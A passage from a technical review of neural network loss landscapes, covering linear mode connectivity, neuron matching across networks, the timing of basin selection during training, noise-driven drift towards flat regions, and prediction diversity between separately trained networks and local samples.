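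As neurons are added, the distance between matched neurons shrinks slowly if their weights spread over many dimensions. If the weights are spread evenly over $k > 2$ dimensions, the distance shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/k}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. Halving it takes eight times as many neurons in three dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. This fits the experiments in the same work, which found that linear connectivity was related to the number of dimensions over which the neurons' weights spread. For deep networks, the work's upper and lower bounds on the required width assume that the neurons' weights are independent, which may not remain true after training.

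Making a network wider can sometimes raise the barrier. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate a teacher network. As the width increased, the barrier after matching fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. Entezari and colleagues had seen a similar peak without matching, at about the width where networks first became able to fit all their training data.

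### Matching two networks or many

Most of this evidence comes from testing two networks at a time, but a set of networks shares a basin only if every pair in it is connected. Suppose one ordering of network B's neurons matches it to A, and a different ordering matches it to C. Both pairs can be connected even if no single arrangement puts all three networks in one basin.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak connectivity, where each pair of networks may use its own reordering of neurons, from strong connectivity, where each network gets one reordering that works with all the others. They argue that the earlier experiments support only the weak version. To test the strong version, they matched networks A and B separately to a third network C, then measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider, for both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, but remained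 much higher than after matching A directly to B. Better matching might lower it further, so the test does not rule out strong connectivity.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the formal statement by Entezari and colleagues is even stronger, because in it the reordering depends on only one of the two networks. SGD is equally likely to produce any ordering of the neurons, so a reordering chosen without looking at the second network is no better than a random one. Taken literally, the statement would mean that sufficiently wide networks need no matching at all.

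Pairwise matches can also be inconsistent with each other. Crisostomi reordered a network's neurons to match a second network, then a third, and then the original. With the matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues, the network ended up in a different basin from where it started. Crisostomi's method avoids this by matching all the networks to a shared arrangement at once. Three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 had no barrier between them at 16 times the normal width.

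Averaging narrower networks worked less well. The average of five ResNets on CIFAR-10 had a test accuracy of 69% after correction with REPAIR. The many-network method of Ainsworth and colleagues gave 50% with the same correction. That method repeatedly matches one network to the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may have high loss when the networks are not yet matched. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, so eight networks take three rounds.

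### More symmetries in transformers

In transformers, reordering neurons covers only some of the changes that leave the function the same. An attention head, the part that decides how much one token draws on another, multiplies the tokens by a matrix $W_Q$ to get queries and by a matrix $W_K$ to get keys. The score for two tokens $x$ and $x'$, written as row vectors, is

$$x\,W_Q W_K^\top x'^\top = x\,(W_Q M)(M^{-1} W_K^\top)\,x'^\top$$

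for any invertible matrix $M$. A permutation is one choice of $M$, but so is a rotation or a change of sign. If one head has the opposite sign from another in every query and key weight, the two compute identical scores. Halfway between them, all these weights are zero and the head attends equally to every token. In general, no reordering can undo the change of sign, so a method that considers only permutations would leave a barrier between two identical functions.

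In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus and colleagues extend linear connectivity to transformers by using a wider set of symmetries. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* reports that, across the literature, linear connectivity typically fails for raw weights but often appears once the symmetries are taken into account. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) continues this work by studying which weight settings make attention compute the same function.

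A barrier that remains after reordering neurons may still be due to other symmetries, and matching over a larger set of symmetries could remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues similarly suggested that, in narrow networks, neurons in one network may correspond to weighted combinations of neurons in the other, rather than to single neurons.

### What matching means for isolated optima

Neuron order accounts for most of the straight-line barrier in several of these experiments. In Sharma and colleagues' VGG-16 networks, matching removed roughly 90% or more of the barrier in error. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding REPAIR removed 74% of the barrier that remained after matching alone. The remaining barrier is an upper limit on what reordering cannot remove, because a better ordering may exist. Very wide networks also make matching look more effective than it is, since in shallow networks the barrier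 shrinks with width even without matching.

Matching neurons moves one network to another point in weight space, so the barrier on the straight line between the original two networks remains. But because so much of that barrier can come from neuron order, a large barrier between two trained networks is weak evidence that they are different kinds of solution.

A low barrier after matching does not show that two networks compute the same function. If they were reordered copies, a perfect matching would give every pair of neurons a correlation of 1, not the observed 0.4. Ainsworth and colleagues matched and averaged five fully connected networks on MNIST. The average had a test loss of 0.073, lower than the five networks' losses of 0.11 to 0.15. Averaging five perfectly matched copies would have left the loss unchanged.

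Networks can be connected in this way even when they have learned different things. Jordan and colleagues, following an experiment by Ainsworth and colleagues, split the training images of CIFAR-100 between two networks. One received 80% of the images from the first 50 classes and 20% of those from the other 50, and the second received the remaining images. Each network was better at the classes it had seen more often. After matching and REPAIR, many of the networks on the line between them had a much lower loss on the full test set than either of the two original networks.

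## When does training settle in one region, and why does it stay there?

Two networks can start from identical weights and still end up with a barrier between them. Their neurons start in the same order, so the barrier must arise during training. Experiments that split one training run at different moments show that a network's final region usually depends on the first few percent of training, or up to about a fifth on harder tasks. Why the network then stays there is less obvious, since low-loss paths lead out of the region.

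### Splitting one run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised the splitting experiment:

1. Train a network for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random image order and its own random alterations of the images.
4. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two finished networks.

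The copies share only their starting weights when $k = 0$, and they are identical, with zero barrier, when $k$ is the last step. The barrier must therefore disappear at some value of $k$, and the experiment was designed to find that value. Frankle and colleagues ignored barriers below 2 percentage points of error, because the curved paths found in 2018 had rises of about that size. The table shows the earliest split that left no barrier in test error.

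| Network | Dataset | Earliest split without a barrier | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (a small classifier) | MNIST | start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 (a larger convolutional network) | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, a split at the start produced a barrier as high as the error of random guessing. On ImageNet, the barriers were slightly higher in training error than in test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 passed the threshold later, and Inception-v3 did not pass it at any split tested.

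A later split also gives the copies less time to move apart. To rule this out as the cause, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but restarted the learning-rate schedule at the split and trained every copy for the full number of steps after it. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so they depend on the state the network has reached by step $k$ rather than on how long the copies train afterward.

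The same test helped explain when pruning works. Frankle and colleagues deleted most of a network's weights, reset the rest to their values at step $k$, and retrained. At the most extreme levels of pruning they studied, the pruned network matched the full one's accuracy only if two retrained copies had no barrier between them. For ResNet-50, pruned copies had no barrier from epoch 5 onward, while copies of the full network had one until epoch 18.

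Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found that the barrier between copies of ResNet-20 disappeared when the copies were split after two to three epochs of shared training, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This also happened with a constant learning rate, so cuts in the learning rate are not the cause. They also tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one image changes the network's outputs on other images. The kernel changed rapidly during the same few epochs, then slowly and at a steady rate. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the final basin is undecided only while the network is still rapidly changing how it generalises from one image to another.

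### One weight is enough

In the splitting experiment, the copies receive different noise at every step after the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained both copies on the same images in the same order, on hardware set to give exactly repeatable results. The only remaining difference was one small change to one copy's weights at a chosen moment.

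At the start of training, a change of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights was enough to produce a large barrier between two ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. Changing a single weight out of about a million was also enough, and that is well below the differences that hardware normally introduces between runs. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made only 0.5% of the way through training, at step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through, it took a change of about 10% of the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier.

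Small differences typically grow exponentially in a chaotic system, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. The name "butterfly effect" therefore fits the sensitivity to small changes but not how the copies separate.

Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start made training less sensitive, as did using a wider and shallower network. Even together, they did not eliminate the barrier after a change at the start. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text reports that larger batches reduce sensitivity and weight decay increases it, while the appendix reports the opposite for both.

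Matching the neurons did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues infer that the copies had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order.

Networks already trained on another task are much less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then on CIFAR-10. Changes of up to 1% of the initial scale left a barrier of 0.00, although the two copies ended up about 40 apart in weight space. But longer training on the first task doesn't always help. The version of the language model BERT with the longest initial training had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks tested.

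Language models trained from scratch can also end up far apart with little barrier between them. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained pairs of GPT-2 models with 124 million weights. The two runs in each pair were identical except that, at step 200 of 9,536, one row of the 256-row batch held a different text. The finished models were 44.1% as far apart as models trained from different seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3.0% as high. Speck and Shepard made the swap only at that step, 2% of the way through training, so the result does not show how much an earlier swap would matter.

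### Ridges between siblings

The barrier between two copies of a network can appear long before the end of training. In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) split a ResNet-20 training on CIFAR-10 into two copies at the start and after 1, 2 and 15 epochs. They measured the training error on the line between the copies for the rest of training.

Siblings that split at the start had a wide stretch of high error between them from then on. Those that split after one or two epochs descended together at first, but a lower ridge rose between them within 10 to 20 epochs and lasted until the end of training. Siblings that split at epoch 15 had only a small bump in error between them.

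Singh and colleagues compare training to walking down a mountainside with ridges at different heights. Two walkers who separate on top of a high ridge may come down on opposite sides of it, while walkers who separate lower down have only smaller ridges between them. Consistent with this, siblings that split earlier had a larger angle between them, measured from the point where they split, and the direction from one to the other settled sooner.

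They also estimated the height of the barrier from the curvature at its two ends. If $d$ is the difference between the siblings' weights, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the Hessians at the two ends, the rise at position $a$ on the line is approximately

$$B(a) \approx \frac{a(1-a)}{2}\; d^\top\big(a H_1 + (1-a) H_2\big)\, d$$

The formula extends the parabola at each end along the line and takes a weighted average of the two. It gives a higher barrier when the siblings are farther apart or when the loss has higher curvature along the line. Singh and colleagues found that its predictions were roughly the right size for ResNet-20.

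The formula overestimates the barrier fourfold in the paper's own one-dimensional example, though. The loss there is $(\theta+1)^2(\theta-1)^2$, with minima at −1 and 1. The curvature at both minima is 8 and the distance between them is 2, so the formula predicts a barrier of $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 8 \times 4 = 4$. The actual barrier, at $\theta = 0$, is 1. Moving the minima closer together doesn't reduce the relative error, since with minima at $-c$ and $c$ the formula gives $4c^4$ and the true barrier is $c^4$. The terms the formula leaves out are as large as the ones it keeps, because the slope must return to zero at the second minimum.

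*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, an invited talk at ICML 2026, continues the ridge account and again stresses the role of curvature. It proposes, as future work, defining ridges mathematically as "restricted local maxima", presumably points that are highest only along certain directions. The account describes the measurements well but is hard to test without such a definition.

A low-loss path can go around a ridge on the straight line between two solutions, so the ridge does not trap a network. In practice, however, SGD rarely moves far along such paths, even though it keeps shifting the weights at random after training has reached low loss.

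### How noise pushes towards flat places

Di Carlo and colleagues propose that the noise itself holds the network back. Their explanation starts from a toy loss with two weights:

$$V(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(y)\, x^2, \qquad g(y) > 0$$

This is a valley whose floor is the line $x = 0$. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, so a network can move along it without crossing a barrier. The function $g(y)$ is the curvature across the valley, so the valley is narrow where $g$ is large and wide where $g$ is small.

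Without noise, a network on the floor would never move. Now add random kicks of equal strength in both directions, with a temperature $T$ that sets their strength. The effect on $y$ follows in three steps:

1. At a fixed $y$, the kicks push $x$ away from the floor and the loss pulls it back. The result is a random spread around zero with variance $\langle x^2\rangle = T/g(y)$.
2. The loss also pushes on $y$, with force $-\partial V/\partial y = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, g'(y)\, x^2$. The force is zero on the floor itself. As soon as a kick moves $x$ off the floor, the force points towards smaller $g$, where the valley is wider.
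3. If $x$ fluctuates much faster than $y$ moves, $x^2$ can be replaced by its average:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\, g'(y)\,\frac{T}{g(y)} = -\frac{d}{dy}\Big[\tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y)\Big]$$

On average, $y$ therefore moves as if the flat floor had a height of

$$V_{\text{eff}}(y) = \tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y)$$

Di Carlo and colleagues give $T \ln g(y)$ because they dropped the factor of one half when they differentiated $V$. The correct force has the same direction but is half as large.

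In the long run, the probability of finding the network at $y$ is proportional to $e^{-V_{\text{eff}}/T} = 1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. Where the curvature is four times as high, the valley is half as wide, so the network is half as likely to be there. Physicists call the force from $V_{\text{eff}}$ entropic because it comes from the amount of room available rather than from a difference in height.

One stiff direction has only a weak effect, but a real network has many, and their factors multiply. Suppose the curvature doubles in 100 stiff directions between one place on the valley floor and another. Each doubling makes the second place less likely by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and all 100 together make it less likely by a factor of $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. The effective height rises by $50\,T\ln 2$, about $35\,T$, even though the loss is the same at both places.

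In SGD, the temperature $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. On a perfectly flat floor, $T$ cancels out of the final probabilities, so more noise makes the network drift faster without changing where it is likely to end up. If the floor slopes, $T$ also affects where the network is likely to end up. The network can drift uphill if the rise in loss is smaller than the drop in $\tfrac{T}{2}\ln g$, summed over the stiff directions.

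The exact numbers depend on the type of noise. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that real SGD noise is neither Gaussian nor independent from one step to the next. It also tends to be stronger in stiff directions. If the noise variance in each stiff direction is proportional to the curvature there, the spread of $x$ is the same everywhere, and the same calculation gives an effective height of $\tfrac{T}{2}\,g(y)$ instead of $\tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y)$. With many stiff directions, this is $T/2$ times the sum of their curvatures. Wei and Schwab (*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, 2019) had already proved that SGD in a valley of minima lowers the sum of the curvatures. Both kinds of noise push SGD towards flatter places, but the factor of $2^{50}$ applies only to the toy version.

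### Drift along a low-loss path

The explanation applies to real networks only if curvature rises between the ends of a low-loss path. Di Carlo and colleagues tested this on AutoNEB paths between Wide ResNet-16-4 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the largest curvature, the sum of all curvatures, and the leading part of the curvature spectrum. All three were higher inside the paths than at their ends.

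The lower loss inside the paths cannot fully explain this, because the loss dropped only between the first and second pivots and then stayed about constant, while the curvature kept rising.

To see whether noise would push a network along the path, they placed networks at various points on it and trained them with a modified form of SGD. After every 15 ordinary steps, this method moved the network to the nearest point on the path. Moving it back after every step would have removed the effect they were testing for. In the toy model, doing so would keep resetting $x$ to zero, and the force on $y$ depends on $x^2$.

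The networks drifted back to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from it took longer. On the last stretch, they moved toward slightly higher loss, which the slope of the loss alone cannot explain.

The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the toy model predicts. Higher learning rates also mean larger steps, so Di Carlo and colleagues compared runs by the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and drift was still faster at higher rates. Adam and SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, produced faster drift than plain SGD.

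The toy model fits the measured drift times less well. The time to drift a given distance grew roughly exponentially with batch size, but on a flat floor it should be proportional to batch size. The rise in loss near the end of the path may explain part of the difference, because it opposes the drift and has more effect when larger batches weaken the noise.

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20, measuring both the loss and the largest curvature along the straight line between siblings. As the split moved later, the loss barrier shrank quickly, but a bump in curvature remained. For each measure, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest. This ratio was larger for the loss when the split came early, but larger for the curvature when it came later. They found the same pattern with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

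They conclude that differences in loss determine the broad region early in training and that entropic forces matter more later, when the network settles within that region. The ratios support this order of events but do not show which force is stronger. Showing that would require comparing the change in loss with the change in $V_{\text{eff}}$, which depends on the temperature and on all the stiff directions, not only the stiffest.

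### Would a freely moving network stay put?

The rise in curvature may partly reflect how AutoNEB finds its paths, since it minimises loss without regard to curvature. The end networks trained for 200 epochs, which gave the noise plenty of time to move them to flat regions, while the path search ran for only 25. A flatter path might therefore exist. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may favour certain paths, but they note that the straight lines between siblings, which involve no search, show a similar bump in curvature. A search that minimised both loss and curvature would be a stronger test.

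The drift experiments also constrained the motion, and the main measurements come from a single path. When Di Carlo and colleagues let SGD run freely, the networks moved away from the path. The experiments therefore demonstrate a force along the path but do not show that a free network would return to the end it came from. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation of why training does not follow low-loss paths to other modes. In a space with millions of dimensions, random steps are very unlikely to keep following a particular route, even if nothing pushes them back.

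Yu and Morozov tested a quasi-Newton method on small MNIST networks. It uses all the training images at every step, so it has no batch noise. When run longer, it reached minima with lower training loss than SGD ever found, and these were farther apart than SGD's minima and did worse on new images. This is expected if noise keeps SGD out of narrow regions. But the method also chooses its steps differently from SGD, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of noise.

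## Do separately trained networks compute different functions?

Fort and colleagues compared the predictions of trained networks directly, because neither a barrier nor a low-loss path between two networks shows whether they compute the same function. They wanted to explain why Bayesian methods, many of which sample weights around a single trained network and average the predictions, do worse in practice than deep ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. They suspected that samples around one network all compute nearly the same function, while new random starts lead to different ones.

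### Measuring the difference

They trained three networks on CIFAR-10: a small convolutional network (64% test accuracy), a medium-sized one (71%), and a ResNet20 (90%). They also ran some of the tests on a ResNet20 for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. Much of the evidence comes from the two plain convolutional networks, which are less accurate than the VGG-16s in the 2018 path experiments (about 93%).

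Two of the measures are simple formulas. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two weight vectors, and disagreement is the fraction of $N$ test images to which the networks give different labels:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{\langle w_1, w_2\rangle}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{w_1}(x_n) \neq f_{w_2}(x_n)\big]$$

The square bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

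Checkpoints from a single run were similar by both measures. Networks from different starts had nearly perpendicular weights, and all pairs disagreed by about the same amount. The main evidence that these networks compute different functions is the disagreement in their predictions. Their perpendicular weights are weak evidence, because random starting points in so many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, the two-neuron network and its swapped copy have a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible value, but a disagreement of 0.

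Fort and colleagues also plotted the training runs with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. Each point represented one checkpoint's predicted probabilities on a set of images, and three runs formed three separate groups. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that strongly separated clusters and barely separated ones can produce the same plot, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE output unchanged. For example, if the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances 31.6 and 31.8, but the plot stays the same. The t-SNE plot of the training runs is therefore consistent with the measured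 disagreement but cannot show how large the differences are.

In an earlier experiment, *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked three random initializations of a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their weights were far apart from the start, but the networks computed approximately the same function before training, and their outputs began to diverge only late in training.

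### Samples near one network

To test the Bayesian half of their hypothesis, Fort and colleagues sampled around a trained network in four ways:

- **Random directions.** Choose a random direction in weight space and step different distances along it.
- **Dropout.** Switch off randomly chosen neurons in the trained network, with varying probabilities.
- **Diagonal Gaussian.** Record the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the last part of training, then draw each weight independently from a bell curve with those values.
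- **Low-rank Gaussian.** Find the few directions in which the whole weight vector varied most over the same period, and draw random combinations of them.

Of the two Gaussian methods, only the low-rank one preserves patterns in how weights move together. If two weights always rose and fell together, the diagonal method would ignore that relationship.

Some samples lay relatively far from the trained network in weight space but made similar predictions. In the t-SNE plots for the small network, none of the four methods produced samples that overlapped with another training run.

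More generally, distance in weight space is also a poor guide to the function because weights can change a lot while the outputs barely change. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) describes large convex regions around a network in which its outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. These regions arise partly because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for many images. Changing its incoming weights has no effect as long as the neuron stays off for those images and the change cancels out on the images that activate it. In one small network, the weights could move about 300 times as far along these directions as along generic ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

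### The diversity–accuracy plane

Any sampling method can change a network's predictions by making the network less accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each sample's accuracy against its disagreement with the original network. They divided the disagreement by $1-a$, where $a$ is the sample's accuracy, because a network that makes more errors can differ from the original on more examples.

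Two idealised cases help in reading the plot. Let $a^*$ be the accuracy of the original network and $C$ the number of classes. If the two networks' predictions are uncorrelated, they disagree when exactly one is right, or when both are wrong in different ways:

$$d_{\text{uncorrelated}} = (1-a^*)\,a + a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The other case is a perturbed copy, which keeps each of the original labels with the same probability and otherwise replaces it with a random different one. If a label changes with probability $p$, the disagreement is simply $p$. The accuracy becomes $a^*(1-p) + (1-a^*)\,p/(C-1)$, since a changed label occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. Solving for $p$ gives

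$$d_{\text{copy}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

Suppose there are 10 classes, the original network has an accuracy of 0.9, and the sample has an accuracy of 0.8. In the uncorrelated case, only the sample is right on 8% of images, only the original is right on 18%, and both are wrong with different labels on 1.8%. The total disagreement is 0.278, or 1.39 after dividing by the sample's error rate of 0.2. For the perturbed copy, the disagreement is 0.9/8 = 0.1125, or 0.56 after the same division. The table gives the results for other accuracies.

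| Sample accuracy | Perturbed copy, $d$ | Perturbed copy, $d/(1-a)$ | Uncorrelated, $d$ | Uncorrelated, $d/(1-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 1.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.1125 | 0.56 | 0.278 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.544 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The two cases differ most when the sample is as accurate as the original, and they coincide when the sample is no better than chance. Fort and colleagues call them the lower and upper limits, but neither is an absolute bound. Two networks with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 can disagree on as few as 10% of images if the second repeats all of the first's errors and adds its own, or on as many as 30% if they never err on the same image.

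On all three datasets, the local samples gained diversity mainly by losing accuracy. Separately trained networks were both accurate and diverse, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks. The samples from the CIFAR-100 network did somewhat better than perturbed copies. A model in which wrong labels change more readily than correct ones fit these samples most closely.

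Separately trained networks still disagreed less than they would if their predictions were uncorrelated, and a different experiment shows roughly how much less. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-14s on CIFAR-10 to about 90% accuracy and found that pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.7% of images. Dividing by the error rate gives 1.07, between 0 for an equally accurate perturbed copy and 1.89 for uncorrelated predictions. These figures also imply that two such networks are both wrong on at least 4.6% of images, nearly half of each network's errors, compared with 1% if their errors were uncorrelated. The networks compute different functions, but Fort and colleagues' phrase "entirely different modes" overstates how different they are.

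### Different errors or different strategies?

The 10.7% disagreement between networks with 10% error is consistent with earlier work, cited in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), in which the disagreement between separately trained copies accurately estimated their test error. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a short proof that the two are equal if the training method is class-wise calibrated. Calibration here means, for example, that of the images that 70% of training runs label "cat", 70% are cats.

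Suppose the other 30% of runs label those images "dog", and the remaining images are dogs. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A single run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42, because the true label has the same distribution as another run's prediction.

When training is calibrated, the disagreement rate is about equal to the error rate for any architecture. Two of the small networks with 64% accuracy should disagree on roughly 36% of images, whatever they have learned, so high disagreement alone cannot show that two networks use different strategies, such as one relying on shape and the other on texture.

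Jordan's experiments provide a better test. If runs fell into a few groups with different strategies, each run would tend to get images that depend on the same strategy right or wrong together. Suppose half of all runs get two images right and the other half get both wrong. Each image is classified correctly in 50% of runs, and both are classified correctly in the same 50%, instead of the 25% expected if the results were independent.

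Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time, and found that whether a run classified one test image correctly was almost independent of whether it classified another correctly. For example, one image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these results were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the measured figure was 21.83%. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

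Jordan also estimated that the runs' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. Each run therefore misclassifies nearly the same share of images, although the particular images vary. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a small number of recurring function-space modes, at least on images like those used in training, but it is compatible with every run reaching a slightly different function.

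### Unfamiliar images

The differences are clearer on images unlike the training data. Fort and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is correct for a digit, so differences between the networks' predictions cannot simply reflect their error rates.

They compared five networks at a time using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $p_m$ for the probabilities that network $m$ gives to the classes and $\bar p$ for the average over the $M$ networks, their formula is

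$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_m \,\Vert\, \bar p\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{c} p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The result is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities, and it grows as they move apart.

| How the five networks were obtained | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
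| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Separate runs differed from each other two and a half times as much as checkpoints from one run did, and eleven times as much as the diagonal Gaussian samples did. Separate runs also diverged the most on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the gap between them and the local samples grew under the corruption.

Jordan found a similar contrast in 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet photographs. The estimated standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Some of the networks are therefore better than others at recognising sketches, although all are about equally accurate on photographs. Training seems to constrain the function more tightly near the training data than elsewhere.

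### Combining new starts with local samples

If separate training runs and local sampling find different functions, using both should help more than using either alone. Fort and colleagues compared four predictors on CIFAR-10: a single medium-sized network, the average of ten samples around it, an ensemble of separately trained networks, and an ensemble with ten samples around each member. Local averaging and ensembling both improved predictions, but ensembling helped more, and the combination did best. Results were similar on corrupted images and on ImageNet. They also noticed that local averaging helped less when the individual networks had reached better optima.

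Adding local sampling to an ensemble helps when the ensemble is small, but not reliably when it is large. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained 30 networks for each of several tasks, including classifying images, judging the sentiment of sentences and predicting a property of molecules. They combined up to 20 networks and scored each ensemble by the probability it gave to the correct answer. SWAG, a sampler that combines the diagonal and low-rank Gaussian approaches, ranked best on average for ensembles of up to five networks, but plain ensembles ranked first with ten or twenty. At those larger sizes, local sampling still helped somewhat on unfamiliar data, but often made predictions on familiar data worse.

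### Does the random start matter?

Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training images separately. Varying either one made the networks' predictions more diverse, but the starting weights had the larger effect. Image order mattered more at higher learning rates. Even with the same starting weights and batches, runs on a graphics processor ended with different predictions, because its arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. On a TPU, Google's specialised processor, such runs always produced the same function.

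Later experiments do not support a special role for the starting weights. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, pairs of ResNet-14s disagreed on 10.7% of predictions when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the image order varied, and 10.5% when the only difference came from arithmetic that was not exactly repeatable between runs. Varying everything at once also gave 10.7%. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced nearly as much variation.

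Training length probably explains much of the conflict. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and compared the result with an unchanged run. After short training, the two networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for runs with different random seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19% respectively. Fort and colleagues trained their two plain networks for at most 40 epochs, which may have been too short for small differences to grow fully. Initialisation can still have its own effect in some settings. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that fixing the image order alone did not reduce disagreement between runs, but fixing the starting weights as well did.

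Starting from a new random initialization is a convenient way to get a different function, but it isn't necessary, because long training amplifies almost any early difference between runs.

### How predictions change along a low-loss path

Fort and colleagues also built a low-loss path between two of their medium-sized networks, using the method of Fort and Jastrzebski. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions changed, and the networks at its two ends computed different functions.

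Two solutions connected by a path of zero training loss can compute different functions, even in a model with only two weights. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = p\,x_1 + q\,x_2$, trained on the single input (1, 1) with target 1, has loss $(p+q-1)^2$. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, as does every point $(1-a,\ a)$ on the straight line between them. But for the new input (1, −1), the output along this line is $1-2a$, which falls from 1 to −1. If the sign of the output is the predicted label, the label flips halfway along the line.

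The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training data, so its outputs for other inputs can change without affecting the loss. Test accuracy can also stay constant, as long as the number of test images the network newly gets wrong equals the number it newly gets right.

The example has no barrier between networks that compute different functions, whereas a barrier separates the two-neuron network from its swapped copy, which computes the same function.

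Low-loss paths also limit what "function-space mode" can mean. Apart from weight decay, the loss depends only on the function a network computes, so a low-loss path through weight space is also a continuous series of low-loss functions. Fort and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with a cartoon that shows modes as separate peaks along a line. The functions at the ends of a low-loss path are distinct, but they are not separate peaks in that sense, because the functions between them have similarly low loss.

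Even networks in the same basin can compute different functions. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, split training runs into many branches after a shared early phase. If the split came late enough, random weighted averages of the finished networks had lower loss than the networks themselves, so loss was low throughout the region between them. Yet when the networks did not fit the training set perfectly, the set of images that all the networks in a region labelled correctly was much smaller than the set that any one of them labelled correctly, so they did not all make the same predictions. The set that networks across all the regions labelled correctly was smaller still, but this result is weaker than it looks, since requiring more networks to be correct can only shrink the set.

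### Stronger ways of sampling

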